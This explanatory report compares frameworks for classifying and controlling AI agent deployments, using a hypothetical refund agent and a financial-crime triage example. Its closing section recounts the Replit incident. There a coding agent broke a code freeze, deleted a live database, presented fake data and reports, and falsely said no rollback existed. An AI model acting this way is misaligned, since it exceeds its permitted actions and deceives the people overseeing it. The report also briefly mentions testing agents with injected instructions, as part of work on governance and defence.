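S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

*T* is the autonomy tier, *O* is the operational design domain (the tasks, data, users and conditions in which the agent is meant to work), *A⁺* and *A⁻* are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and *C* is the control envelope, the full set of limits around the agent. The complete Profile combines this scope with the supporting evidence (*E*), the pass-or-fail conditions (*F*), the rules for how long the claim remains valid (*V*), and the identity of the deployment and the people who sign for it (*I*):

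P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}.

The claim is useful because each part can be tested, whereas the claim that an agent is "safe" has no obvious test. A domain claim is false if the agent keeps operating after it leaves its domain. An action claim is false if the agent's credentials allow something outside the permitted set, even if the agent has never tried it. An envelope claim is false if a documented control is missing from the running system.

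### Autonomy tiers and the approval log

Like the levels of driving automation, each tier of the autonomy scale depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T0** | Reads and suggests; a person does the task | Not applicable | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
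| **T1** | Helps with single actions, which a person starts one by one | The person | Drafts one client email on request |
| **T2** | Works through several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person | Fills in a loan application, pausing before each write to a system |
| **T3** | Handles the whole task and asks for help with uncertainty or defined hazards | The person, after a handoff | Closes low-scoring trading alerts and escalates unfamiliar ones |
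| **T4** | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system, by entering a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |
| **U** | Unprofiled: its limits, permitted actions or fallback are unspecified | Undefined | A refund agent with no owner and no payment limit |

A finding of status U requires the organisation to fix the deployment, suspend it or formally accept a high risk. The other tiers are not ranked from safe to dangerous. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state can be safer than a T3 agent that relies on an inattentive person.

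The boundary between T2 and T3 depends on how reviewers behave. A company can configure an agent to wait for approval, but the approvals protect no one if reviewers accept everything by reflex. Hsu and colleagues therefore classify the deployment by its approval log. For a T2 deployment, the log should show reviewers taking time over proposals, editing some and rejecting others. If it shows that reviewers consistently accept proposals by reflex, the deployment is T3, even if its settings require approval. The assessor also checks whether the screen showed reviewers the specific account or file that the action would affect.

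Suppose two employees divide the refund agent's 1,000 daily proposals between them and review them in an eight-hour day. Each has less than a minute per proposal, which limits how careful the review can be. If the agent gets 150 proposals wrong and the employees reject or change only five, at least 145 errors get through. The retailer's policy describes a T2 deployment, but in practice it has a T3 deployment.

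The log is much less informative when the agent is rarely wrong. If the agent makes only five errors in 1,000 proposals, a perfect reviewer would reject five and a reviewer who never reads them would reject none. Both would approve more than 99% of proposals, so their approval rates would look almost the same. Reviewers of such an agent are also the most likely to develop automation complacency, the decline in attention when people supervise a system that is usually right.

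The paper's method is to have test software plant clearly wrong proposals among the real ones. The software records whether the reviewer catches each one and blocks the action if the reviewer approves it. The share that reviewers catch is an estimate of *c*, the fraction of errors that controls stop before they do harm.

If the retailer plants 50 wrong refunds over a month and its employees catch 35, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. At that rate, employees would miss about 45 errors a day from the agent that makes 150, and one or two from the agent that makes five.

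The accuracy of these estimates depends on how obvious the planted errors are. A refund of $5,000 on a $50 order is easy to spot, so a test full of such cases would overstate how many ordinary mistakes reviewers catch. Reviewers who know about the test may also pay more attention while it runs. Hsu and colleagues ask for protections against using the results to punish staff, and leave open whether the test predicts how people respond to unusual real cases. They also set no numerical cut-off between careful and reflexive approval, so two assessors could read the same log and assign different tiers.

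For a T3 agent, the main test is the handoff to a person. The assessor checks whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long the person takes to respond and gain competent control, what information that person receives, and what the agent does while it waits. A fast acknowledgement is little use if the person then needs twenty minutes to understand the case.

### Operating domain and permitted actions

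The operational design domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance, from mortgage applications to insurance claims, and expect the list to grow. The retailer might limit its refund agent to consumer orders from one country. If a customer writes that a product injured someone, the agent should recognise that the case is outside its domain and either stop or pass it to a person. The paper calls this boundary detection and tests it separately from whether the agent follows escalation rules.

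Twelve classes describe what an agent may do, ordered roughly by how hard an action is to undo and how serious its consequences are.

| Class | Examples | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** Read | Query transactions, search policies | Nothing to undo |
| **A2** Analyse | Score or simulate in memory | Nothing to undo |
| **A3** Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Fully |
| **A4** Recommend or route | Suggest a decision, escalate a case | Fully |
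| **A5** Write internally | Add a case note, open a ticket | Yes |
| **A6** Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Partly |
| **A7** Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | With difficulty |
| **A8** Transact within limits | Block a card, place a hold | Partly |
| **A9** Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| **A10** File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
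| **A11** Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | No, and it increases other risks |
| **A12** Delegate | Create sub-agents, pass on credentials | Extends the agent's reach |

A refund agent described as only able to propose payments would have A1 to A4 in its permitted set and A9 in its prohibited set. That description would be false if the agent's credential could still release a payment. Systems of several agents need to be tested as a whole, because one agent might retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, even though none could do all three alone.

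On this scale, an autonomous agent that only reads ranks as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. That ranking ignores the sensitivity of what the agent reads, so a Profile includes six more facts alongside the tier: the sensitivity of the data, whether the agent's actions can be reversed, its effect on customers and markets, whether its tools are fixed in advance, who is responsible for the model and infrastructure, and how many parties it affects.

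### The control envelope

The paper lists 55 controls in six layers:

- **Model:** the agent writes out its plan before acting, flags irreversible steps, cites evidence and refuses work outside its scope.
- **Tools:** credentials follow least privilege, transactions have caps on value and frequency, and dangerous tools are simply absent.
- **Harness:** the software around the model enforces approval gates, logs every tool call, limits time and spending, and includes a tested kill switch.
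- **Environment:** the agent runs apart from production systems where possible, with restricted network access and a way to roll back changes.
- **Between agents:** systems of several agents check messages, restrict delegation, isolate credentials and limit how far a failure can spread.
- **Control plane:** platforms that host many agents register each one, require evaluation before release and introduce changes in stages.

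Most of the model layer works only if the model behaves as intended, whereas a payment cap or a tool withheld from the agent works however the model behaves. Hsu and colleagues want assessors to test the layers together, because each can catch failures that the others miss.

A Profile describes the controls an organisation has chosen and tests whether they exist. It doesn't certify that the envelope is strong enough, and it leaves the choice of controls to the organisation and its regulators. A bank could therefore have an accurate, independently tested Profile of a weakly controlled agent, though a reader would at least be able to see the weakness.

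### Pass-or-fail floors, assurance levels and expiry

Floors are minimum conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. For example, a coding agent that attempts a catastrophic action during the test fails a safety floor, and this blocks the Profile even if the agent completes most tasks well.

Three assurance levels grade the evidence behind the claim.

| Level | Who tests the agent | What the result supports |
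|---|---|---|
| **1. Asserted** | No one; software compiles documents and settings, and a named owner signs | What the organisation believes it has deployed |
| **2. Validated** | The organisation, in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| **3. Verified** | A qualified independent assessor, using the same tests | The same, without relying on the organisation to test itself |

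Level 1 takes little enough effort to apply to every agent in an organisation, and it can reveal some controls that are documented but not enforced. If a policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credential allows writing, the Profile must record the conflict. Each entry also lists its source, such as a measurement, a configuration file, a signed document or a statement from the owner.

The four parts of the claim can reach different levels, and the headline level is the lowest of them:

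L = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}.

Suppose an outside assessor verifies the refund agent's permitted actions and control envelope, and the retailer itself tests the operating domain. If the retailer takes the autonomy tier from the settings and never examines the approval log, the headline rating is Level 1. The approval log is still necessary at Level 3, because no outside test environment can reproduce how the retailer's employees behave.

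A Profile can also carry a separate benchmark flag, which the agent earns by running through hidden, changing scenarios in an environment that several organisations share. The results allow comparison between organisations but may be less informative about a particular production system, so the flag doesn't raise the assurance level.

A Profile expires after a set period or when something important changes, whichever comes first. Both worked examples in the paper last one month. Changes that normally void a Profile include:

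- a new operating domain or a more consequential class of action
- the loss of a critical control
- new access or a new owner
- new paths for delegating work between agents
- a change to the model or harness that could alter tested behaviour

Retesting agents after changes helps keep their classifications current, but it could be expensive. If a vendor updates its model every few weeks, a bank with hundreds of agents would be retesting almost constantly. Hsu and colleagues haven't settled which changes require a full re-evaluation and which need only a partial one.

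### Platforms that host many agents

Some companies now create agents faster than anyone could assess them individually. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. Separate Profiles would also miss shared faults, such as a credential template that gives every new agent excessive access.

The proposed solution is a Platform Baseline Profile, which limits what any agent on the platform can do. The platform must enforce a maximum autonomy tier in software, keep a closed register of approved tools, isolate data, and record the permissions of every session. It must also version its components and track which agents depend on each one.

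Each agent on the platform has its own Profile but inherits these limits. An independent assessor can verify the platform once, and the bank can then generate Level 1 Profiles automatically for most agents and reserve closer testing for the riskier ones.

The baseline covers only containment, so it doesn't show whether any agent does good work. It also concentrates risk, because a single session that exceeds the ceiling disproves the platform's claim and voids every Profile that depends on it. No one has yet settled how to test such a claim across thousands of changing agents.

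### Worked example: triaging financial-crime alerts

Banks use software that raises an alert when a customer's transactions look suspicious. In the paper's example, an agent investigates alerts about retail customers. It handles two patterns, structuring (splitting up transactions to avoid a reporting threshold) and moving money rapidly through accounts. It gathers the history, drafts a description of what happened and recommends what to do.

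The claim places the agent at T2 and permits classes A1 to A4. An analyst must approve each outcome, the agent has read-only access to customer data, and the system keeps a record of the evidence. The agent may not close a case, file a report with a regulator, freeze an account, or contact the customer or anyone else outside the bank.

Applying the paper's test methods to this claim gives a plan along these lines:

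- **Autonomy:** The bank examines how long analysts spend on recommendations and how often they edit or reject them. It also plants recommendations to dismiss alerts that plainly show structuring.
- **Domain:** A tester submits an alert about trade-based laundering, which the claim excludes. The agent fails if it produces a recommendation instead of stopping, even if the recommendation is right.
- **Actions:** The tester checks whether the agent's credentials can close a case, then tries to induce it to do so with instructions hidden in a payment reference.
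- **Envelope:** The tester attempts to change customer data through the agent's access, and tries to reconstruct a past decision from the record alone.

Suppose the log shows that analysts accept almost every recommendation within a few seconds. Then the T2 claim fails, and the action claim is also in doubt. Officially the agent only recommends, which is class A4, but if no one reads its recommendations, it is in effect closing cases itself, which is class A6 and prohibited. The bank could restore proper review, for example by giving analysts fewer alerts. Otherwise it would have to reissue the claim at T3 and test the handoffs.

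The strictest floor in this example is that the agent must never invent facts in a draft. If 499 drafts are accurate and one contains a transaction that didn't happen, the agent fails. A larger test is more likely to find that draft. An agent that invents a fact in one draft out of 500 has about an 82% chance of producing 100 drafts with no invented facts (0.998¹⁰⁰). The bank would need to test roughly 1,500 drafts for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. The paper calls for more runs where errors are serious but sets no number, so "passed the floor" could mean passing a test of 100 drafts or one of 1,500.

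### Missing evidence

The Profile still needs a trial. The paper reports no results from real deployments, and its worked examples are illustrations. The first phase of its plan would check whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Later phases would measure what Profiles cost to produce and check whether testing finds surprises, such as permissions broader than the written policy.

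There is also no evidence that agents at higher assurance levels cause fewer incidents. Hsu and colleagues list this kind of prediction among their open questions. A simple comparison could mislead, because organisations would probably seek Level 3 for their most dangerous agents. Verified agents might then have more serious incidents than asserted ones even if verification helped. A fair study would have to compare agents with similar tasks and permissions.

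The shared benchmark does not exist yet either, and Hsu and colleagues expect it to be the most expensive part of the programme. In a separate proposal for grading agent products, MLCommons (2026) describes existing agent benchmarks as unsuited to real deployment decisions, especially where errors could be severe. MLCommons has a stake in that assessment because it develops benchmarks and sponsors the Profile. The common vocabulary is also unsettled. The Responsible AI Institute, for example, has launched TrustX, a bank-led effort to develop its own shared approach to autonomous finance.

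## Which frameworks sort agent deployments, and by what axes?

Several published frameworks give an organisation with hundreds of agents a quick way to decide which ones to examine closely. Most sort agents by what they can do, how freely they act or how much is at stake, and some also grade the organisation's controls. The frameworks from OWASP, Gartner, MIT and the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel differ from the grid of reliability and governance mainly in having no axis for how often an agent is wrong.

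### OWASP's matrix of adoption and governance

The Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, comes close to the grid. It appeared in June 2026 in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. One axis is the kind of agent a company has adopted, and the other is how mature the company's governance is.

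Most maturity models grade only the organisation. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*, a guide from a security vendor, counts five independent AI maturity models released between August 2025 and June 2026. The one from the Cloud Security Alliance, for example, grades twelve categories on five levels. The OWASP matrix separates a company's refund agent, which can pay out money, from its meeting summariser, which can't, but an organisation-wide scale would give both the same grade.

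Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), an article on the model's launch, lists six adoption tiers.

| Tier | What defines it |
|---|---|
| **AT0** Shadow AI | Staff use AI tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| **AT1** Vendor-embedded assistant | The vendor controls it completely |
| **AT2** Platform-integrated | It runs on an AI platform with the organisation's data but can't execute arbitrary code |
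| **AT3** Citizen-developer agent | Staff set it up without writing code, and it acts on real data |
| **AT4** Code-executing agent | It writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges |
| **AT5** Custom in-house agent | The organisation built it and controls its identity, tools and boundaries |

The article also lists four levels of governance:

- **Level 0:** The organisation has no policies for agents, keeps few logs and treats incidents as ordinary IT faults.
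- **Level 1:** Pilot projects run without defined limits on autonomy or rules for escalation, and accountability is diffuse.
- **Level 2:** Formal policies require a person for high-impact decisions. There is a named owner and a log, but monitoring is only periodic.
- **Level 3:** Dashboards track unusual behaviour in real time, kill switches can pause agents, and software enforces the policies.

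Published accounts give different sizes for the matrix. Cycode counts nine tiers and five levels, or 45 cells. Infosecurity Magazine lists fewer, but Cycode's count is probably right, because the magazine's lists omit multi-agent systems, federated systems and adaptive automated enforcement, even though it says the axes extend to them.

Each cell is green if governance matches the deployment, yellow if security and governance teams may lack full oversight, and red if the deployment has advanced further than its governance. By these definitions, a vendor's meeting summariser (AT1) at a Level 2 company should be green, because the agent can do little that periodic monitoring would miss. A custom agent (AT5) at the same company is more likely to be yellow, because it could make thousands of changes between checks. A code-executing agent (AT4) at a Level 0 company should be red, because it can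 alter live systems and nobody would have logs showing what it did.

According to Cycode, OWASP marks a few combinations as do-not-deploy below governance level 3. It also treats shadow AI as a tier that organisations can only eliminate, because they can't govern tools they don't know about.

Ariel Fogel, a co-lead of the OWASP report, told the launch audience, "Don't operate in the red cells." A company in one can invest in controls designed for agents, or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new controls would have to work at the agent's speed. They include live baselines of normal behaviour, automatic containment, and short-lived credentials that let staff trace and limit each action.

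Of the two refund agents described earlier, the *unsupervised* one makes five errors a day but has no owner or payment limit, and the *supervised* one makes 150 but needs an employee's approval for every refund. Both are AT5 if the retailer built them. The unsupervised agent is at Level 0 or 1 and almost certainly red. The supervised agent is at about Level 2, though it also has a kill switch, which belongs to Level 3.

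The adoption tiers don't consistently reflect how dangerous an agent is, however. The unsupervised agent would be AT3 if a customer-service manager had assembled it on a no-code platform, and AT1 if it had come with the retailer's helpdesk software, yet it could have the same power to make payments in each case. The tiers partly reflect who built the agent. This matters for fixing it, because a retailer can add a payment limit to its own agent but may have to ask a vendor to add one to the vendor's agent.

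For the same reason, OWASP's second remedy may not change a deployment's position in the matrix. If the retailer takes away the unsupervised agent's payment credential, the agent can do far less harm, but it is still a custom in-house agent and stays at AT5.

The governance levels have a similar problem, because they mix facts about the company with facts about the deployment. Level 2 gives a chief AI officer as its example of a named owner, but a retailer could appoint one and still have nobody responsible for the refund agent.

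### Gartner's levels of autonomy

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, distinguishes an agent's ability to act from the scope of its access. For example, two agents might have the same ability to send emails without approval, but one that can read every customer's file could leak much more than one that can read only a product catalogue.

Gartner argues that many companies either lock down all their agents or trust them all, and that both approaches fail. Heavy controls on simple agents slow work and drive staff to use agents without the organisation's knowledge or approval, known as shadow agents. Light controls on autonomous agents let serious errors through. Shiva Varma, a Gartner analyst, told CIO Dive that many teams discover only at scale or in production that a tool can do things it shouldn't.

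Gartner's alternative is to match the controls to four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent does | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Observe** | Reads defined sources and shows the result only to the user who asked | Limited data access, user login, usage logs, basic tests |
| **2. Advise** | Drafts and recommends; a person reviews the output and carries out the action | Level 1 controls, accuracy tests, training on when to rely on the agent |
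| **3. Act with approval** | Writes data, sends messages or changes settings after a person approves each action | Security tests, approval records, an incident plan specific to the agent |
| **4. Act autonomously** | Acts within set limits; people review exceptions, logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, fast rollback, automatic shut-off, a clear owner |

The unsupervised refund agent is at Level 4 with almost none of the Level 4 controls. The supervised agent's level depends on who makes the payment. If the employee makes it, the agent is at Level 2 and needs no payment credential. If the agent makes it after the employee clicks to release it, the agent is at Level 3 and holds a credential that an attacker or a software fault could misuse.

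Gartner calls for accuracy tests from Level 2 upward, but it doesn't use reliability to set an agent's level. An agent that barely passes therefore gets the same controls as one that passes easily.

The scale also loses much of the distinction Gartner starts from, because access and action rise together on a single axis. For example, an agent might search all of a bank's customer records every night for signs of fraud and send its findings to an investigator. It can't write to any system, which suits Level 1 or 2, but it runs unattended and can read every customer record. A separate axis for access would make it easy to classify.

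Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they find only after incidents in production. It gives no sample or method. The forecast counts enterprises, not agents, so a bank that downgrades one of its 300 agents would presumably count as much as a bank that shuts down all of them. The 40% may refer to all enterprises or only to those with autonomous agents. A figure of 40% of all enterprises would be surprising, since Stanford's AI Index found agent deployment below 10% in nearly every business function.

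The forecast is therefore an analyst's judgment that such withdrawals will be common. A demotion can also be good governance rather than a failure. An example would be moving the unsupervised refund agent from Level 4 to Level 3 until it has an owner and a payment limit, ideally before an incident.

### MIT's grid of ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) classifies decisions instead of agents. Its AI Decision Matrix, from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, has one axis for ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and one for risk (how serious and irreversible a wrong answer would be). Most of the examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty agents in early 2026.

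| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **High ambiguity** | **Exploratory:** let people experiment. *Generating ideas for a marketing campaign* | **Strategic:** people lead and AI advises. *Balancing power use and capacity in the network* |
| **Low ambiguity** | **Routine:** automate and monitor. *Selecting customers for a campaign* | **Consequential:** automate within guardrails and manage exceptions. *Upgrading a customer's plan* |

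In the matrix, Sebastian and colleagues divide each decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the result, rather than assigning the whole decision to a person or an AI. For a routine decision, people set the rules in advance, the AI acts and learns, and a human process owner watches for patterns. For a strategic decision, executives control the framing and the learning, and the AI only supports the action.

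A company might turn its tolerance for risk into rules for consequential decisions. One NZ's leaders, for example, decided that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer. They used this constraint to choose which customer interactions an agent could handle alone and which needed a person. The company also starts new agents on small groups of customers before expanding their use.

In the matrix, a single $50 refund under a clear policy is a routine decision to automate. A claim that a product injured someone is more ambiguous and much riskier, so it belongs with strategic decisions. One agent can therefore face decisions from several cells, and a single label for the whole agent would hide this.

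Looking at one decision at a time can hide the total risk. One wrong refund costs little, but an agent that misreads the refund policy could affect a whole day's requests, worth $50,000. Sebastian and colleagues describe consequential decisions as ones with broad impact, so the choice of refund policy would be consequential even though each refund is routine. A retailer using the matrix would need to classify both the policy choice and the individual refunds.

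The MIT matrix comes closer to reliability than the other schemes because it considers ambiguity, and ambiguous decisions are often harder to get right. But ambiguity is a property of the decision, and two agents can have very different error rates on the same clear-cut task. Both refund agents fall under "routine", so applying the matrix literally would favour automating even the one that is wrong 150 times a day. Sebastian and colleagues note that many companies keep people closely involved until they have confidence in an agent. That confidence amounts to a judgment about reliability, but the matrix's axes don't include it.

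A deployment can also move within the matrix. One NZ's marketing teams began by using agents to help create content, with people judging the results. They are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which Sebastian and colleagues treat as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions. As with authority creep, someone has to notice the change and reclassify the work.

The matrix draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The interviews are good evidence of how executives divide work between people and AI, but they don't show that companies using the matrix make fewer mistakes. One NZ also approved the company material the researchers used.

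### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), classify agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks and settings it can handle). The classification doesn't include the organisation's controls, but an agent's profile across the four dimensions can inform the choice of governance.

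The refund agent is narrow and has a fairly simple goal. Its efficacy is limited to digital systems, though it can move real money through them. The unsupervised version has much more autonomy than the supervised one, and more efficacy too if it alone can issue refunds.

Because the profile leaves out governance, a regulator can ask what controls a given kind of agent needs without first knowing what controls it has. But the profile alone can't identify a dangerous deployment, because a highly autonomous agent with strict payment limits could have a similar profile to one with no limits. Efficacy is also different from reliability, since an agent with production credentials can have a large effect on a database whether it updates the right records or deletes them.

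### Where the verdicts differ

The schemes give the two refund agents quite different verdicts. The table assumes that the retailer built both agents.

| Scheme | Unsupervised agent (5 errors a day) | Supervised agent (150 errors a day) |
|---|---|---|
| **OWASP** | AT5 at Level 0 or 1; red | AT5 at about Level 2; probably yellow |
| **Gartner** | Level 4, without the required controls | Level 2 or 3, with some of the required controls |
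| **MIT** | Routine; automate and monitor | Routine; automate and monitor |
| **Kasirzadeh and Gabriel** | Narrow, with high autonomy | Narrow, with low autonomy |
| **Agent Reliability Profile** | U (unprofiled) | T2, if employees really review the proposals |
| **Reliability and governance** | Reliable but poorly governed | Unreliable but well governed |

Now suppose the unsupervised agent gets worse and makes 150 errors a day instead of five. With no controls, all of them reach customers. If each is a wrong payment of $50, the daily cost rises from $250 to $7,500. The agent moves to the worst cell of the reliability and governance grid, but its position in the OWASP, Gartner and MIT schemes stays the same.

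A security framework has good reason to leave out the error rate. An agent that handles honest customers well may still follow instructions that a fraudster hides in a refund request, so the payment limit has to work even when the agent is fooled. The error rate can also change suddenly when the vendor updates the model. On this view, a company should set its controls according to the worst the agent could do.

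That is sound advice for payment limits and credentials, but it doesn't determine how many employees the retailer needs. A reviewer has to find 150 mistakes a day with the supervised agent, but might have to find five with a better one.

### How the two axes interact

Controls can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If employees catch 70% of the supervised agent's errors, a manager who looks only at completed refunds sees an error rate of 4.5%, although the agent's own rate is 15%. If the manager then removes the reviewers because the agent seems dependable, harmful errors return to 150 a day.

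The retailer can avoid this mistake by recording the agent's proposals before any control changes them. The share of proposals that are wrong is the agent's error rate, *e*, and the share of wrong proposals that controls stop is the catch rate, *c*. From completed refunds alone, the retailer can calculate only *e* × (1 − *c*), which is 4.5% for this deployment but would also be 4.5% for an agent with no controls that is wrong 4.5% of the time.

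Some effects are harder to separate. In the Princeton fault tests, software retried failed tool calls before the agent saw an error, so the software accounted for part of the agents' near-perfect scores. Limiting an agent's domain is a governance decision, but it can also make the same model more reliable within that domain. If the retailer sends foreign-currency orders to staff, Agent B's accuracy in the earlier consistency example rises from 80% to 100%.

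Reliability also affects governance through automation complacency. Suppose the retailer replaces the supervised agent with one that makes only five errors a day, and the employees then catch 20% of errors, down from 70%. Four errors a day would get through instead of one or two. The better agent would still be a large improvement, though smaller than the retailer expected.

The axes therefore can't be fully independent, but both remain useful if the organisation measures them separately. When it places a deployment on the reliability axis, it should state which domain and software the test covered. It should base the governance placement on testing the controls with known errors, because a low complaint rate could result from either a good agent or good controls.

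### Whether two axes are enough

An agent's cell in the OWASP matrix also doesn't show how much harm a mistake could do. Cycode contrasts an agent that proposes code changes for an internet-facing payment service with one that reorganises a documentation site. Both could be code-executing agents at the same company, and so share a cell, but a mistake in the payment service could put customers' money at risk. The grid of reliability and governance has the same weakness, as the example of the $50,000 insurance claims showed.

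The OWASP matrix also doesn't record who checked an organisation's claim. In a blog post about the matrix, *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme imagines two organisations that both place themselves at Level 3. One relies on its own team's word, while the other has had an independent assessor attack its systems and publish reproducible evidence. Both occupy the same cell, though a buyer or regulator would have much more reason to trust the second organisation's claim.

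Saleme proposes the type of evidence as a third axis, with five classes borrowed from an evaluation of payment systems for agents. The weakest is reading the documentation. The stronger ones are watching how a system responds to a request, watching whether the payment settles, replaying attacks, and confirming that separate contexts stay isolated. Each class limits how strong a claim the assessor may make.

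Suppose a tester asks the retailer's payment system for a $5,000 refund on a $50 order, and the system refuses. The tester can claim that the system refused that request, but not that the retailer enforces its limit, because the same money might still go out as a hundred refunds of $50. To support the broader claim, the tester would have to try such routes and check which payments settled. Saleme calls confusing these two claims the most common failure in reports on agent security.

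Self-assessment seems to be especially unreliable for AI. Cycode cites a survey in which 90% of organisations claimed visibility into their AI, while 59% confirmed or suspected shadow AI. If these are the same respondents, at least 49% gave both answers. Cycode benefits from this conclusion because it sells tools for discovering AI use, and a company can suspect a few unapproved tools while still seeing most of its AI. Even so, a company can't place an agent in any grid if it doesn't know the agent exists.

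Evidence for a placement is better recorded beside it than as another axis. Two organisations with the same controls govern their agents equally well, whoever checked, but an outsider may have more reason to be confident about one than the other. The Agent Reliability Profile handles this with assurance levels, and Cycode suggests a simpler rule for maturity models. Every claimed level should have an artefact behind it, such as a log of blocked actions, that a named person can produce within one business day, and the cell stays blank if there isn't one.

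More axes would also undermine the main advantage of a grid, which is that an organisation can apply it to hundreds of agents. Grading stakes and evidence on three levels each would turn OWASP's 45 cells into 405. Cycode already doubts that companies can fill in 45, and would prefer three levels, assessed honestly, with evidence for each. At the launch, John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's AI security project, similarly warned that new guidance imposes a "cognitive tax" on the teams that keep receiving it.

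A coarse grid is easiest to defend when it is used for sorting. If a company has 300 agents, a first classification at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, while testing each agent for two days would take 600 working days. The company could sort all 300, then test the ones that can move money, change live systems or read sensitive data. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Sotiropoulos recommended a similar order: finding the most advanced agents, starting with the riskiest work, and either improving the controls or constraining the agent.

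This defence depends on the company treating missing information as a warning. If an owner guesses that a dangerous agent is well governed, the agent gets a good rating and nobody examines it. Leaving the rating blank until someone produces evidence means the agent is examined first. Two axes can be enough to decide what to test next, but permission to act without approval should also depend on the stakes and on tested controls.

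### Whether the schemes predict incidents

The published support for these schemes is mostly expert judgment and does not compare incident rates between cells. Gartner's release reports no incident data, the MIT interviews were not designed to count failures, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions are conceptual.

The OWASP report is the framework most closely tied to real incidents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that its 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition links software vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports to nearly every category of agent risk. In one incident, people who installed a software update during a certain period also received an autonomous attack bot called hackerbot-claw. This evidence shows that the risk categories are real, but not that agents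 in red cells fail more often than agents in green ones.

Coding agents account for most of the new attack data, but they also make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, according to Help Net Security. A high number of incidents among code-executing agents could reflect greater danger, wider use or both. To tell these apart, researchers would need incident rates per deployment or per thousand actions.

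A proper test would classify a large group of deployments in advance, follow them for perhaps a year and compare the rates of harm in each cell. It would also have to account for differences in detection. The retailer whose unsupervised agent keeps logs that nobody reads might report no incidents while the retailer with careful reviewers reports dozens, which would make weak governance look safer. The researchers would therefore have to look for harm themselves, for example by auditing a random sample of refunds from both retailers.

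## What goes wrong when an agent is unreliable and poorly governed?

When the retailer's refund agent makes 150 errors a day and nothing limits or checks its payments, each missing control adds to the damage. Broad permissions let the agent turn a wrong decision into a wrong payment. Without an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's consent, nothing stops that payment. Since nobody reads the logs, the agent can repeat the same mistake for weeks. If the retailer can't reverse the payments, it won't get the money back even after it finds the mistake. At $50 each, a month of these errors costs $225,000.

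That figure reflects how often the agent errs, but not how far one error can spread. A fault that made the agent pay a whole year's refunds a second time would cost $18.25 million, more than its ordinary mistakes would cost in six years. A more reliable agent would make both kinds of error less often, but only a limit on payments would reduce the loss from the large one. The potential damage also depends on the organisation's size. Fortune (2026) contrasts small teams, which can absorb mistakes, with companies like Amazon, where one bad software release can affect millions of customers.

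### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit sells a coding service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent about nine days in July 2025 building an app with it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his posts by date, and SaaStr later published its own account.

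The first days went well, and Lemkin had a prototype within hours. By 18 July he was complaining that the agent hid bugs behind fake data and reports. He had also declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

The agent kept making changes, and after some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on the live database and deleted records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It could do this because the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised.

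When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted breaking his instructions and wrote, "I panicked instead of thinking," according to Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. That message doesn't reliably explain the cause, because a language model composes its explanation after the event and can get it wrong. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he couldn't roll it back. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

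The lasting damage was therefore limited. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin described the product as a demo app, though the data were real, and estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work. The agent broke another code freeze on 20 July, seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one on Replit.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that day that the agent had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. In his post, which NDTV reproduces, he promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also gave the agent access to Replit's recovery documentation and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Replit now documents a stricter arrangement, in which the agent reads live data from a read-only copy of the database.

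Most steps in the incident involved both a reliability failure and a governance failure.

| Event | Failure of reliability | Failure of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Changes during the freeze | The agent repeatedly broke a clear instruction | No software enforced the freeze |
| The deletion | The agent answered empty results with destructive commands | It could write to live data, and no approval gate stood in the way |
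| Fake data and reports | The agent presented invented results as real | Lemkin had to discover the problem himself |
| The rollback claim | The agent stated a falsehood with confidence | It had no access to the recovery documentation |

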